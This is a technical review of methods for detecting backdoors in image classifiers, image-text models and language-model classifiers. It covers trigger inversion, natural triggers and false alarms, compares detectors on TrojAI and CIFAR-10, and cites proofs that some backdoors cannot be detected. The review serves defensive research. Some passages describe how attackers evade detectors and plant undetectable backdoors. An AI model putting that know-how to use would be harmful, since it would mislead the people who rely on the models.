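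The anomaly index needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, so it suits a model with a moderate number of classes and one clear outlier. The p-value is better when there are many classes or the defender wants to set the false alarm rate. With two classes neither works, because only one number remains to fit once the suspect is left out. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend the p-value only for many more than two classes. They instead computed the difference between the two classes for a language model that sorted reviews into positive and negative, and compared it across ten models. The five backdoored models stood out, but a defender with a single model has nothing to compare it with.

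### Results on known and hidden models

Wang and colleagues tested the anomaly index on their six backdoored models and the clean counterparts. All six backdoored models had an index above 3 and all the clean ones were below 2, so the test classified every model correctly. It was less precise about the target class, flagging 23 classes besides the true target in the backdoored YouTube Face model and one extra class in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues reply that flagging these classes gives the user a useful warning, because they really are easier to reach than the rest, and that their repair methods fix all flagged classes without harming the model's accuracy. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to repair the model, but someone looking for the attacker's target in the YouTube Face model still has 24 candidates.

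The clear separation did not hold for larger networks. Qiu and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored model for each combination of four architectures and two datasets. The anomaly index classified both models correctly in only one of the eight combinations. It flagged both models in two others and missed the backdoor in the remaining five.

The TrojAI competition provided a much larger test. The organisers kept the test models on their own server and ran the teams' detectors there, so the teams did not know which models contained backdoors. Reese and colleagues report how three teams did with trigger inversion. The first number in each cell is the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The number in brackets is the cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers.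 Lower is better, and a detector that gives every model a 50 per cent chance of containing a backdoor scores 0.69.

| Image classification round | Purdue | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
| December 2020 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| February 2021 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |
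| September 2022 | – | 0.86 (0.48) | – |

The two better teams' detectors were consistently good at ranking models by how likely they were to contain a backdoor. Indiana's detectors ranked them better than chance, but gave such extreme probabilities when they were wrong that assigning 50 per cent to every model would have scored better. These results do not show what a defender could expect from Neural Cleanse alone, because the teams could tune their detectors on hundreds of similar models with known labels, and the best detectors combined the trigger search with further checks.

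Even a detector with an AUC of 0.9 gives many false alarms when backdoors are rare. About half the models in the competition contained a backdoor. Suppose instead that a company screens 1,000 downloaded models, of which 10 contain one. If its detector catches all 10 but also flags 5 per cent of the clean models, it will flag about 60 in total, and about five out of six of those will be clean.

### Small triggers that nobody planted

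Most of the false alarms come from natural triggers. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clean, publicly available ImageNet model. A patch of 25 × 25 pixels in the corner of a photograph makes the model classify 78 per cent of hummingbirds as juncos, another small bird. When enlarged, the patch resembles the eye and beak of a junco. The search has found a small pattern containing features that the model learned to associate with juncos.

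Natural triggers are smallest when two classes look alike. In the second round of TrojAI, the models classified artificial traffic signs, each a coloured shape with a symbol in the middle. One clean model had two classes that were both blue octagons and differed only in the symbol. A trigger that turns one into the other only has to cover the symbol, so it is about as small as one an attacker would plant. Neural Cleanse and another inversion method, ABS, flagged this model as backdoored. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40 per cent of the 552 clean models in that round's training set had natural triggers hard to distinguish from planted ones.

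The 2019 paper on the order-statistic test describes a mild form of the same problem. If a model already mistakes some images of one class for another, the search needs a smaller change to reach its success threshold. The paper corrects for this by fitting a curve to the trigger sizes and misclassification rates recorded during the search. This correction helps only with pairs of classes that the model already confuses. Even if a model classifies both blue octagons perfectly, a small patch can be enough to switch its prediction from one to the other.

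A stricter size limit does not solve the problem, because planted triggers vary so much in size. In the second round, the planted patches covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues set the limit for ABS at 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. A lower limit reduces false alarms but misses larger triggers. Having few clean images also makes false alarms more likely, because it is easy to find a pattern that works on all of them. In the fourth round, there were only two to five per class.

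### Checking which features a trigger uses

Liu and colleagues' method, Ex-Ray, takes a trigger that another method has recovered and checks whether it works through the features that already separate the two classes, such as the junco's beak. A natural trigger should, but a planted one should work through something else, because an arbitrary purple polygon has little to do with the difference between two traffic signs.

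Ex-Ray makes this comparison inside the network, because the same feature can appear in different places in different images. It picks a layer near the output, where each feature map (the output of one filter across the image) tends to represent a fairly abstract feature. It then looks for the smallest set of feature maps that distinguishes the original class $V$ from the target class $T$. To describe the set, it uses a mask $M$ with one value from 0 to 1 per feature map. If $g$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, $h$ is the rest, and $x_V$ and $x_T$ are images of the two classes, the mask must satisfy

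$$h\big(g(x_V)(1-M) + g(x_T)M\big) = T$$

$$h\big(g(x_T)(1-M) + g(x_V)M\big) = V$$

The first condition means that copying the selected features from $x_T$ into $x_V$ makes the network output $T$. The second means that copying the same features from $x_V$ into $x_T$ makes it output $V$. Reese and colleagues illustrate this with two people who differ only in their noses, so swapping the noses swaps their identities.

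Ex-Ray uses gradient descent to find the smallest such mask, once for clean images of the two classes, which gives $M_1$, and once for images of $V$ with and without the recovered trigger, which gives $M_2$. To measure how much the masks overlap, it adds up the smaller of the two values at each feature map and divides the total by the sum of the smaller mask. With four feature maps, $M_1 = (1, 1, 0.5, 0)$ and $M_2 = (1, 0.5, 0, 0)$ have an overlap of 1.5 / 1.5 = 1, so the trigger uses only features that already separate the classes and counts as natural. If $M_2$ is $(0, 0, 0.5, 1)$, the overlap is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third, which suggests a planted trigger. Because gradient descent can find different masks for the same features, Ex-Ray also tests each mask on the other's images. If each still swaps the classes at least 80 per cent of the time, the trigger counts as natural even when the overlap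 is low.

The second condition matters because a trigger can work by hiding features of the original class instead of adding features of the target. In one clean model, the trigger looked just like the target's symbol, but the masks shared only one feature map when they satisfied only the first condition, and many when they satisfied both.

Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to ABS and tested the combination on models with known labels. The table covers backdoors with patch triggers. The result before each arrow is for ABS alone, and the result after it is for ABS with Ex-Ray.

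| Models | Backdoored, clean | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 276, 552 | 254 → 198 | 218 → 19 | 71% → 88% |
| TrojAI round 3 | 252, 504 | 235 → 200 | 208 → 46 | 70% → 87% |
| TrojAI round 4 | 143, 504 | 137 → 105 | 355 → 53 | 44% → 86% |
| ImageNet | 7, 17 | 7 → 7 | 7 → 0 | 71% → 100% |

Without Ex-Ray, ABS was hardly useful at these settings. Calling every model clean would have been right 67 per cent of the time in rounds 2 and 3, and 78 per cent in round 4. Ex-Ray removed most of the false alarms, but in round 2 it also misclassified 56 real backdoors as natural, about a fifth of those that ABS had found. Whether Ex-Ray is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm a missed backdoor would do.

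The gain also held on the organisers' hidden models. ABS alone had an AUC of 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 in rounds 2, 3 and 4, and adding Ex-Ray raised it to about 0.90 in all three. Both methods are from the Purdue team, so much of the team's success seems to come from recognising natural triggers.

Liu and colleagues also tried existing attribution methods for the same task. They identified the most important neurons for images with the trigger and for images of the target class, then compared the activations. On the round 2 patches, DeepLIFT left only 11 false alarms but kept just 152 of the 254 detected backdoors. Occlusion, which covers parts of the input to see what matters, left 24 false alarms and kept 173 backdoors. Liu and colleagues explain that attribution methods find features that are important for one class, but this task requires features that distinguish two classes. For the two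 blue octagons, the shape and colour may well be important to both classes, but only the symbol distinguishes them.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, build a similar idea into the search itself. A class with strong features of its own can cause a false alarm in a clean model or hide the true target in a backdoored one, so their method, class subspace orthogonalization, penalises candidate triggers that move an image's internal features towards those typical of the target class. Small triggers for a clean class rely mostly on such features, so the penalty makes them harder to find, while the backdoor to a true target class still works. They report that, with the penalty added, three earlier detectors for image classifiers found more backdoors and raised fewer false alarms.

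### Searching for compact and varied triggers

SRI's method, TopoTrigger, instead changes which triggers the search favours. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem that the space of possible triggers is enormous, so a search that only minimises size can end at many patterns unrelated to the attacker's.

The method adds two priors, which are terms in the objective that favour some triggers over others. One favours masks made of few separate pieces, since a planted patch is normally a single piece. Mask values range from 0 to 1, so the number of pieces depends on the threshold above which a pixel counts as part of the mask. The method therefore uses persistent homology, which tracks the pieces as this threshold changes and records the range of thresholds over which each one lasts. Total variation also discourages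 scattered dots, but it measures the edges of a mask, so a single patch with a ragged outline can score as badly as several neat ones.

The other prior favours diverse triggers. The search runs several times, and each run penalises triggers similar to those already found. This helps when a class has both a natural and a planted trigger, because a single search might find only the natural one. It also helps when the defender does not know the target class.

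The extra runs produce many candidates, most of them irrelevant. TopoTrigger describes each by its shape, its colours, its number of pieces and how well it changes the predicted class, and passes these measurements to a second neural network that decides whether the model has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed other published methods on the first and fourth rounds of TrojAI, and that both priors contributed. (The inversion method TABOR also adds penalties to reduce false alarms.)

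The second network has to learn from models with known labels, and Reese and colleagues found that its accuracy rose by about 10 per cent for every tenfold increase in the number of these models. An organisation that screens many similar models could build such a collection, but a buyer with one unusual model probably could not and would have to compare the model's classes with each other instead.

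### How natural triggers compare with planted ones

The TrojAI organisers studied natural triggers separately, starting from the clean models that at least half the teams had misjudged. These made up 14, 3, 8 and 4 per cent of the clean test models in the first four image classification rounds, and only one of 108 in the last, round 11. The 3 per cent in round 2 isn't directly comparable with the much higher 40 per cent that Liu and colleagues estimated, because the organisers used each team's best detector, which may already have filtered out natural triggers, and counted a model only if at least half the teams misjudged it.

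The organisers then compared the misjudged models with 10,000 random groups of clean models from the same round to find settings that the misjudged models had in common. In some rounds, the misjudged models had received stronger adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it. This is puzzling because the organisers introduced adversarial training in round 3 to push the classes further apart and suppress natural triggers. The pattern did not appear in every round, and many models with the same settings were judged correctly. Reese and colleagues do not claim that adversarial training caused the errors.

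In a second experiment, the organisers measured how well natural triggers work on the traffic sign models of round 11. They optimised patches of several sizes, either on the sign or in the background, and recorded how often each patch changed the prediction to a consistent wrong class. They ran each attack five times from different starting points.

Large patches worked on nearly every model, clean or backdoored, because a big enough patch in effect becomes the main sign in the image. Small patches on the sign itself, covering 5 to 15 per cent of it, were more informative because the planted patch triggers looked like this. Their success rates were similar overall on clean and backdoored models, but only backdoored models had patches that succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Many of these patches were rediscovered backdoor triggers. Where the attacker had planted a trigger for the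 class being attacked, 73 per cent of them led to the attacker's target class, and most looked like the original trigger. When the organisers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted backdoor, the difference between clean and backdoored models disappeared.

Planted triggers in TrojAI almost always had a success rate near 100 per cent, so Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are a weaker class of attack. This suggests that one could fix the size of triggers and compare their success rates, whereas Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate at 99 per cent and compares sizes. The result may not hold for other models, though. Round 11 had almost no commonly misjudged clean models, so it was not a hard test. The junco patch had a success rate of 78 per cent in a clean model, which is close to the rates of planted triggers.

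The models also responded to particular patterns in the patch, not merely to having part of the image covered. In the background, black squares and random noise had no effect, and pictures of unfamiliar signs worked on some models but much less well than optimised patches. On the sign itself, all three had some effect, but less than optimised patches.

### When a natural trigger is a false alarm

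A buyer who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with a model should treat a natural trigger as a false alarm. Liu and colleagues argue that any model that separates hummingbirds from juncos may have such a trigger, and its creators should not be blamed for it. They compare backdoor detectors to virus scanners, which people stop trusting if they raise too many false warnings.

Someone who wants to know what the model relies on would view the same patch differently. The model does classify most hummingbirds as juncos when a small beak appears in the corner, and a person could exploit this by printing that beak on a sticker, without having touched the training data. In a satellite-image example from Reese and colleagues, a classifier may learn that a football pitch means a school, because schools often have one and military bases rarely do. An army that finds this out could hide a base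 from the classifier by building a pitch on it.

They propose measuring such a weakness by how much one attribute raises the error rate while the true class stays the same. For an attribute $Z$ that changes from $z'$ to $z$, and a true class $y$, the effect is

$$P(\text{error} \mid Z = z,\, Y = y) - P(\text{error} \mid Z = z',\, Y = y)$$

If the model misclassifies 40 per cent of bases with a pitch and 10 per cent of bases without one, the effect of the pitch is 0.30. This calculation treats the attributes as independent of the class and of each other. If bases with a pitch also tend to be in towns, part of the 0.30 may come from the surrounding buildings.

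The right response also depends on where the trigger came from. Liu and colleagues advise against using a model with a planted backdoor. If training a new one is too expensive, they advise removing the backdoor, which they found easier than removing a natural trigger. When a natural trigger connects two classes that look alike, there is little to repair, and the user should be careful with those classes. When it connects two classes that look nothing alike, the training data probably contains too many images with some irrelevant feature, and better data would help.

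### Whether the two can be told apart in principle

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. The argument concerns defenders who inspect a training set for stamped images. For example, in a collection of traffic sign photographs, every sign with a small white square in the corner might have the label "speed limit". An attacker may have added those images, or one manufacturer may put a white square on its signs and make only speed-limit signs. The images and labels could be identical in both cases, so no procedure that uses only them can give the right answer both times.

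The argument also applies to trained models. Two identical training sets, used in the same way, produce identical models, so trigger inversion must return the same trigger for both. The mask norm, the anomaly index and the features that Ex-Ray compares will also be the same. The two cases differ only in how the white squares got into the data, which can't be determined from the weights.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption about how backdoors differ from natural features, and that it is better to state that assumption openly. They assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They define "strongest" formally, derive a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees under that assumption, and report that it works well in practice. The algorithm examines the training examples, so a defender who has only the trained model cannot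 use it.

The methods for trained models make similar assumptions. Neural Cleanse assumes that a planted trigger is much smaller than any natural one, and the blue octagons are a counterexample. Ex-Ray assumes that a planted trigger uses features that do not already separate the two classes, so an attacker might evade it by using a junco's beak as the trigger. TopoTrigger assumes that the trigger is compact and resembles the triggers in the models used to train its second network.

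These assumptions are reasonable for many attackers. A white square is easy to plant and works on almost every image, whereas a trigger that imitates a natural feature limits the attacker's choice and may be less reliable. But because the assumptions are about people, measuring the model can't confirm them. To find out whether somebody planted a suspicious trigger, a defender would have to look beyond the model, for instance at the training images or the supplier's records of where they came from.

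## What to do when the trigger is not a small fixed patch

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with one mask and one pattern, and assumes the mask is small. This works for a trigger like a white square in the corner of an image. But an attacker can also tint a whole photograph or bend it slightly, and a small mask with a single pattern may not be able to reproduce that change. Later methods mostly apply the mask to features inside the network instead of to pixels.

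### Four assumptions about the trigger

The basic search assumes that the same pattern works on every image, whatever its class, and that it covers few pixels and stays in one place.

Some triggers differ from image to image. The IAD attack gives each image its own pattern. WaNet warps the picture slightly, so the change to each pixel depends on the picture. Neural Cleanse's search can still reach its 99 per cent success rate, because a large enough patch moves images into any class. But the mask for the target class is then about as large as the others, so the anomaly index stays low and the model looks clean. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Neural Cleanse flagged none of 60 models with an IAD backdoor. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that it identified the target class among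 the ten CIFAR-10 classes in 18 per cent of trials for IAD and 16 per cent for WaNet, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

A colour filter or a faint picture laid over the whole image breaks the assumption that the trigger covers few pixels. If a pattern covers a 32 × 32 image at 20 per cent strength, its mask norm is 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205. Tao and colleagues measured an average of 53 for the classes of a clean CIFAR-10 model, so a norm of 205 would not look unusually small. But Neural Cleanse flagged 59 of 60 models with a blended trigger of this strength. The models presumably respond to a small part of the pattern if that part is strong enough, and experiments with Cognitive Distillation, a method based on mask explanations, showed that image-wide triggers often work this way. The search can therefore detect a large trigger only if a small fixed patch has the same effect.

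The search can still find a patch that works anywhere in the image, because such a patch also works in any one spot. However, the position it finds doesn't show where the attacker will put the patch. A patch that works only on a particular object is harder to find, because the object is in a different place in each photograph. A single mask would have to cover all those places, so it should come out large and spread out.

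Finally, a source-specific trigger works only on images of one class. A search that uses images from every class except the target must find a pattern that also changes the predictions for images the trigger doesn't affect, so the mask ends up as large as in a clean model. Searching each pair of source and target classes separately helps if the trigger is otherwise an ordinary patch. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on 20 models whose triggers were source-specific and also varied between images, and it flagged none of them.

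These failures are hard to notice because the search always returns a working trigger for every class, and nothing in the output shows that the description of the trigger was wrong.

### Moving the mask to the features

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) proposed searching for the trigger among the network's internal features. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the model after the last convolutional layer. As with Ex-Ray, $g$ is the part that computes the features and $h$ is the rest.

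The method relies on the fact that a trigger works whatever the image shows. The features that activate the backdoor should therefore take similar values on all triggered images, while the other features vary freely. For example, if a network has three features and the backdoor depends on the third being 5, triggered images might have the values (1, 2, 5), (4, 0, 5) and (2, 7, 5), which all lie on the plane where the third feature is 5. Wang, Mei and colleagues plotted the features of models with six kinds of backdoor and found that most triggered images lay close to such a plane, including those with warped or image-specific triggers.

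FeatureRE searches for the plane and for a way of changing images that puts them on it. The change is a neural network $F$, which takes an image and returns an altered one, so it can treat each image differently. The objective is

$$\min_{F,m}\; \ell\big(y_t,\; h((1-m)\,g(x) + m\,q)\big), \qquad q = \text{mean of } m\,g(F(x)) \text{ over the clean images}$$

This is the stamping formula again, but with features in place of pixels. The mask $m$ selects features, and $q$ holds the values to put there. Three limits apply to the search:

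- The altered image must stay close to the original.
- The selected features must take nearly the same values on all altered images.
- The mask may cover at most about 5 per cent of the features.

Without the network $F$, the search could choose feature values that no image produces. With it, $q$ comes from actual altered images.

FeatureRE replaces the pixel mask norm with the size of the feature mask, but uses this size only as a limit. It reports a backdoor if the recovered feature values send more than 80 per cent of images to the candidate class.

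Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with K-Arm, which uses the same kind of pixel mask as Neural Cleanse, but not with Neural Cleanse itself. They used CIFAR-10, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models per attack. When the trigger was a patch, K-Arm classified all the models correctly and FeatureRE classified 98 per cent correctly. For IAD, K-Arm's accuracy fell to 55 per cent, close to guessing, while FeatureRE's was 95 per cent. FeatureRE needed only ten clean images per class, though its accuracy dropped quickly with fewer. When an attacker designed the training to defeat FeatureRE, its accuracy fell to 65 per cent, but the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94 to 87 per cent.

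Other groups got weaker results with FeatureRE. In tests by Xu, Huang and colleagues, it found the true target class in only 18 per cent of trials for WaNet and 22 per cent for IAD. Their test was stricter because it required the right class, not just a correct verdict on whether the model had a backdoor, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the method depends heavily on its settings.

### Learning a space in which the trigger is simple

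FeatureRE assumes that the trigger has a simple form in one particular layer. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, argue that inversion methods fail to generalise because they leave out the space in which the attacker constructed the trigger. A patch is simple in terms of pixels, a warp is simple in terms of positions, and a reduction in the number of colour shades is simple in terms of numerical values. UNICORN therefore learns the space together with the trigger. It uses a transformation $\phi$ that can be reversed, and the altered image is

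$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\,\phi(x) + m\,\Delta\big)$$

The method transforms the image with $\phi$, stamps a pattern on the result through a mask, and transforms it back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. The search adjusts $\phi$, its inverse, the mask and the pattern to lower the cross-entropy for the candidate class, while keeping the mask small in the transformed space and the altered image close to the original.

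Mask size is harder to interpret in UNICORN than in Neural Cleanse, because UNICORN's search also chooses the space in which it measures the mask. With enough freedom, the search may find a space in which a small mask is enough to exploit an ordinary weakness of a clean model. That could be why UNICORN wrongly flagged 20 of 60 clean models when Xu, Liu and colleagues tested it. It still classified 79 per cent of all their models correctly, compared with 61 per cent for Neural Cleanse.

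### Starting from what the defender has

Both of these methods try to find the backdoor's features directly, although the defender has no triggered images. Xu, Huang and colleagues turn the problem around. The defender does have clean images, so their method, BTI-DBF, first looks for the features that the model needs to classify those correctly and treats the rest as possible backdoor features. The first step is

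$$\min_m \; \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(y,\, h(g(x)\,m)\big) - \ell\big(y,\, h(g(x)(1-m))\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct class of the clean image $x$. The first term is small if the features selected by the mask are enough to classify the image. The second term has a minus sign, so it rewards a mask that leaves only useless features behind.

The second step trains a network $G$ that alters images. It keeps the selected features as they were and changes the remaining ones as much as possible:

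$$\min_G \; \sum_x \Big[\big\|(g(x) - g(G(x)))\,m\big\| - \big\|(g(x) - g(G(x)))(1-m)\big\|\Big] \quad \text{with } \|x - G(x)\| \le \tau$$

Neither step uses a target class. The defender runs the model on the altered images and takes the most frequently predicted class as the target, without searching for a trigger for each class separately. The only measure of the trigger's size is $\tau$, the limit on how far an altered image may be from the original.

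Xu, Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each attack, with different target classes, and ran every method five times on each.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse found the target class | BTI-DBF found the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 100% |
| Faint image-wide pattern | 100% | 100% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 16% | 100% |
| Different for each image (IAD) | 18% | 100% |
| Fewer colour shades (BppAttack) | 16% | 98% |

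Separating the features is essential to BTI-DBF. Without this step, it found the target class in only 22 to 68 per cent of trials, depending on the attack. A BTI-DBF run took about 60 seconds, and UNICORN took more than 20 times as long. Every model in this test had a backdoor, so the test did not measure false alarms.

### Adding noise to the weights

Xu, Liu and colleagues found that nothing in the objective of BTI-DBF's first step keeps the mask small, so the search can select every feature. The first term is then as low as the model's ordinary loss, and the second term is computed on all zeros, from which the model can't predict anything useful. In one model with a patch backdoor, the mask norm was 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, which left almost no features to examine for a backdoor. In their tests, the original method flagged only 5 of 20 models with a patch backdoor and none of 20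 with a blended one. They used a different criterion from the one in the table above, but that hardly explains such a large disagreement between the results.

The repair is the penalty from Neural Cleanse, $\lambda|m|$, now applied to the feature mask. With it, BTI-DBF flagged 18 and 20 of the same models. BAN, the method that Xu, Liu and colleagues propose, uses this corrected step and adds a disturbance of the network itself:

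1. Multiply each weight $w$ by $1 + \delta$ and each bias $b$ (a constant that a neuron adds to its input) by $1 + \xi$. Choose the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that raise the loss on clean images the most, within a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.3, a weight of 2 can end up anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6.
2. Find the feature mask on the undisturbed network, using the BTI-DBF objective plus $\lambda|m|$.
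3. Run the clean images through the disturbed network, keeping only the features outside the mask, and record the predicted classes.

The disturbance causes errors that spread over many classes in a clean model but concentrate in the target class in a backdoored model, which has a shortcut to that class. BAN uses this difference to decide whether a model is backdoored, so it doesn't need to recover the trigger. The mask norm only helps to separate the features.

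Xu, Liu and colleagues made the most useful comparison, using three network architectures on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table is the number of models flagged out of 60, summed over the three architectures.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, corrected | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Faint image-wide pattern | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
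| Warping | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Different for each image | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Fewer colour shades | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Correct overall | 61% | 73% | 79% | 86% | 97% |

Neural Cleanse still does better than the three earlier feature-based methods on the triggers it was designed for, and it raised no false alarms. A defender who expects an ordinary sticker therefore has little reason to stop using the pixel mask. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a search favouring strong backdoor features can miss a simple patch because a patch changes the features less than a warp does. BAN flagged all 20 models with the source-specific trigger.

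I would not take the 97 per cent as a forecast, though.

Its creators chose the attacks and ran all the methods themselves, and the images are only 32 × 32 pixels. BTI-DBF also looked nearly perfect before another group tested it.

### Image-text models

*CLIP-Inspector* deals with a backdoor that is hard to find even in the image features. CLIP turns an image and a text such as "a photo of a cat" into lists of numbers, called features, and picks the class whose text features are most similar to the image features. Companies often adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which leaves the image and text networks unchanged and trains only a small extra network that adjusts the text for each image. An attacker who controls this training can put the backdoor in the small network. The trigger then hardly changes the image features but shifts the text features strongly towards the target class.

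The triggers in question are mostly faint and spread over the whole image. CLIP-Inspector therefore drops the mask and looks for a change $\delta$ that it adds to every image:

$$\min_\delta \; -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big[s_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \ne c} s_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big] \quad \text{with } |\delta| \le \tfrac{4}{255} \text{ at every pixel}$$

Here $s_c$ is the similarity between the image and the text for class $c$. The search raises the candidate class's similarity above that of its strongest competitor. Size is the largest change to any single pixel, and a change of 4/255 is too small for a person to notice.

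CLIP-Inspector then compares the classes by how well the changes work, not by their size. It gives each class a score that rises with the attack success rate and falls with the loss, then flags any class whose score is at least two standard deviations above the mean. In models with one type of backdoor, the change recovered for the target class succeeded on 91 per cent of images, while those recovered for other classes succeeded on about 5 per cent. The search needs about 1,000 images, which can be unlabelled and unrelated to the model's task.

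The test covered ten clean and 40 backdoored models. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 correctly and had an AUC of 0.973. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.495, which is no better than guessing. CLIP-Inspector flagged 37 of the 40 true target classes and three clean classes, while Neural Cleanse flagged four true target classes and 140 clean ones. These false alarms differ from the CIFAR-10 comparison above, where all of Neural Cleanse's errors were missed backdoors. According to the paper, a search for a sparse trigger pushes a few pixels to extreme values and can't reproduce a faint change.

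CLIP-Inspector's three errors occurred on datasets whose classes the model separated poorly. Nobody has tested the method on semantic triggers, in which an ordinary object or property of the scene activates the backdoor.

### Searching for words

Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the search can't move in small steps. Li and colleagues point out that a list of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion phrases of three tokens. Their method, CSO-LLM, treats a language model as a classifier, for instance one that answers "positive" or "negative" to a film review, and builds candidate triggers one token at a time. It looks for the phrase $z$ with the lowest score

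$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

$M_t$ is the probability of the correct class minus that of the candidate class $t$, averaged over clean texts of the other classes with the phrase added. If a phrase makes the model 95 per cent sure that a negative review is positive, the difference for that review is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. $C_t$ is the penalty on features typical of class $t$. It is the cosine similarity (from −1 to 1) between the shift that the phrase causes in the internal features and the direction from the original text to texts of class $t$.

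One of their backdoored models shows why the penalty matters. Its trigger was "Tell me seriously" and its target class was "positive". Ranked by $M_t$ alone, the best single token was "Effective" ($M_t$ = 0.241, $C_t$ = 0.327), which pushes any review towards "positive", and "seriously" ($M_t$ = 0.798, $C_t$ = 0.100) came 830th. With $\lambda$ = 50, the scores are about 16.6 for "Effective" and 5.8 for "seriously", so "seriously" rises to second place and "Effective" falls to 2,354th.

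The method keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding each possible token to them in every order, and keeps the 20 best results. It repeats this until a longer phrase barely improves the score. The number of tokens therefore replaces the mask norm, although the verdict depends on $M_t$. With only two classes, the method reports a backdoor if the best phrases have an average value below −0.9. With five or more classes, it uses the order-statistic p-value.

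Neural Cleanse can't search over tokens, so Li and colleagues compared CSO-LLM with other text methods and with their own search without the penalty. On small models that classified film reviews, CSO-LLM found the backdoor in at least nine of every ten backdoored models for each trigger and poisoning method, and flagged none of the ten clean models. Without the penalty, the search flagged all ten clean models and never identified the right target class in a backdoored one. On larger models with seven classes, CSO-LLM recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens in one set of ten models and all 30 in another. Two earlier inversion methods, DBS and PICCOLO, recovered at most two tokens.

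The search is slow, taking 1,400 minutes for a model with 0.6 billion weights and two classes. A faster version takes 20 minutes because it runs gradient descent on the vectors that represent tokens. The vectors it finds need not correspond to real words, so it detects backdoors without recovering the trigger phrase. The penalty can also make the search miss triggers made of words typical of the target class. CSO-LLM missed one such trigger in all ten models, although a filter for out-of-place words removed it from the reviews.

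All of this assumes that the model chooses from a short, fixed list of answers. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for language models that generate free text, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, neither of which can be expressed in a short phrase.

### What a person can still see

A recovered patch is a picture with a position, so a person can compare it with a junco's beak or a traffic sign symbol, search camera footage for it, and form an opinion about whether somebody planted it. A person can't do any of this with a feature mask. In one of the networks that Xu, Liu and colleagues used, the mask consists of 8,192 numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning.

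FeatureRE and BTI-DBF produce altered images, and subtracting the original from the altered image shows the change. But the change can be different for each image, so there is no single trigger to look at. If the change is a slight warp, the difference will mostly show the outlines of whatever is in the picture. The changes that CLIP-Inspector recovers are invisible unless amplified, and even then they probably look like noise. Text is the exception, since anyone can read a recovered phrase. In an earlier version of their method, Li and colleagues found "Tell me seriously" at the top of the list for one model, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and a reader can easily see what these phrases have in common.

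A recovered trigger that means nothing to a person can still be used to repair the model. CLIP-Inspector added the recovered change to clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the models a little further. The average attack success rate of the original triggers fell from 84 to 6 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy. The recovered change had evidently captured much of what activates the backdoor, but it doesn't help a person judge whether the pattern is an attacker's work or a natural trigger. That judgement matters more with these methods because a more flexible search can also find more weaknesses in clean models.

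### Backdoors that no efficient method can detect

Each repair widens the range of triggers that a defender can find, but no efficient search can find them all if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, meaning that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this by showing how to plant a backdoor so that no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from a clean one.

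One of the two main results they proved applies to any kind of model, but assumes the defender can only send inputs and read outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Inputs that activate the backdoor act as signed messages, so a defender without the key has practically no chance of finding one by trial. Trigger inversion uses the weights, so this result does not rule it out.

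The other result does cover defenders who have the weights, the architecture and even the training data. It applies to certain algorithms that learn from random features, drawing part of the model at random and training the rest on top. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Trigger inversion must fail on such a model, since a search that reliably found the trigger would also reveal that the backdoor exists. Unlike the models in Khaddaj and colleagues' argument, which are identical and differ only in their histories, the backdoored model here behaves differently from a clean one on some inputs, but finding those inputs would take too long.

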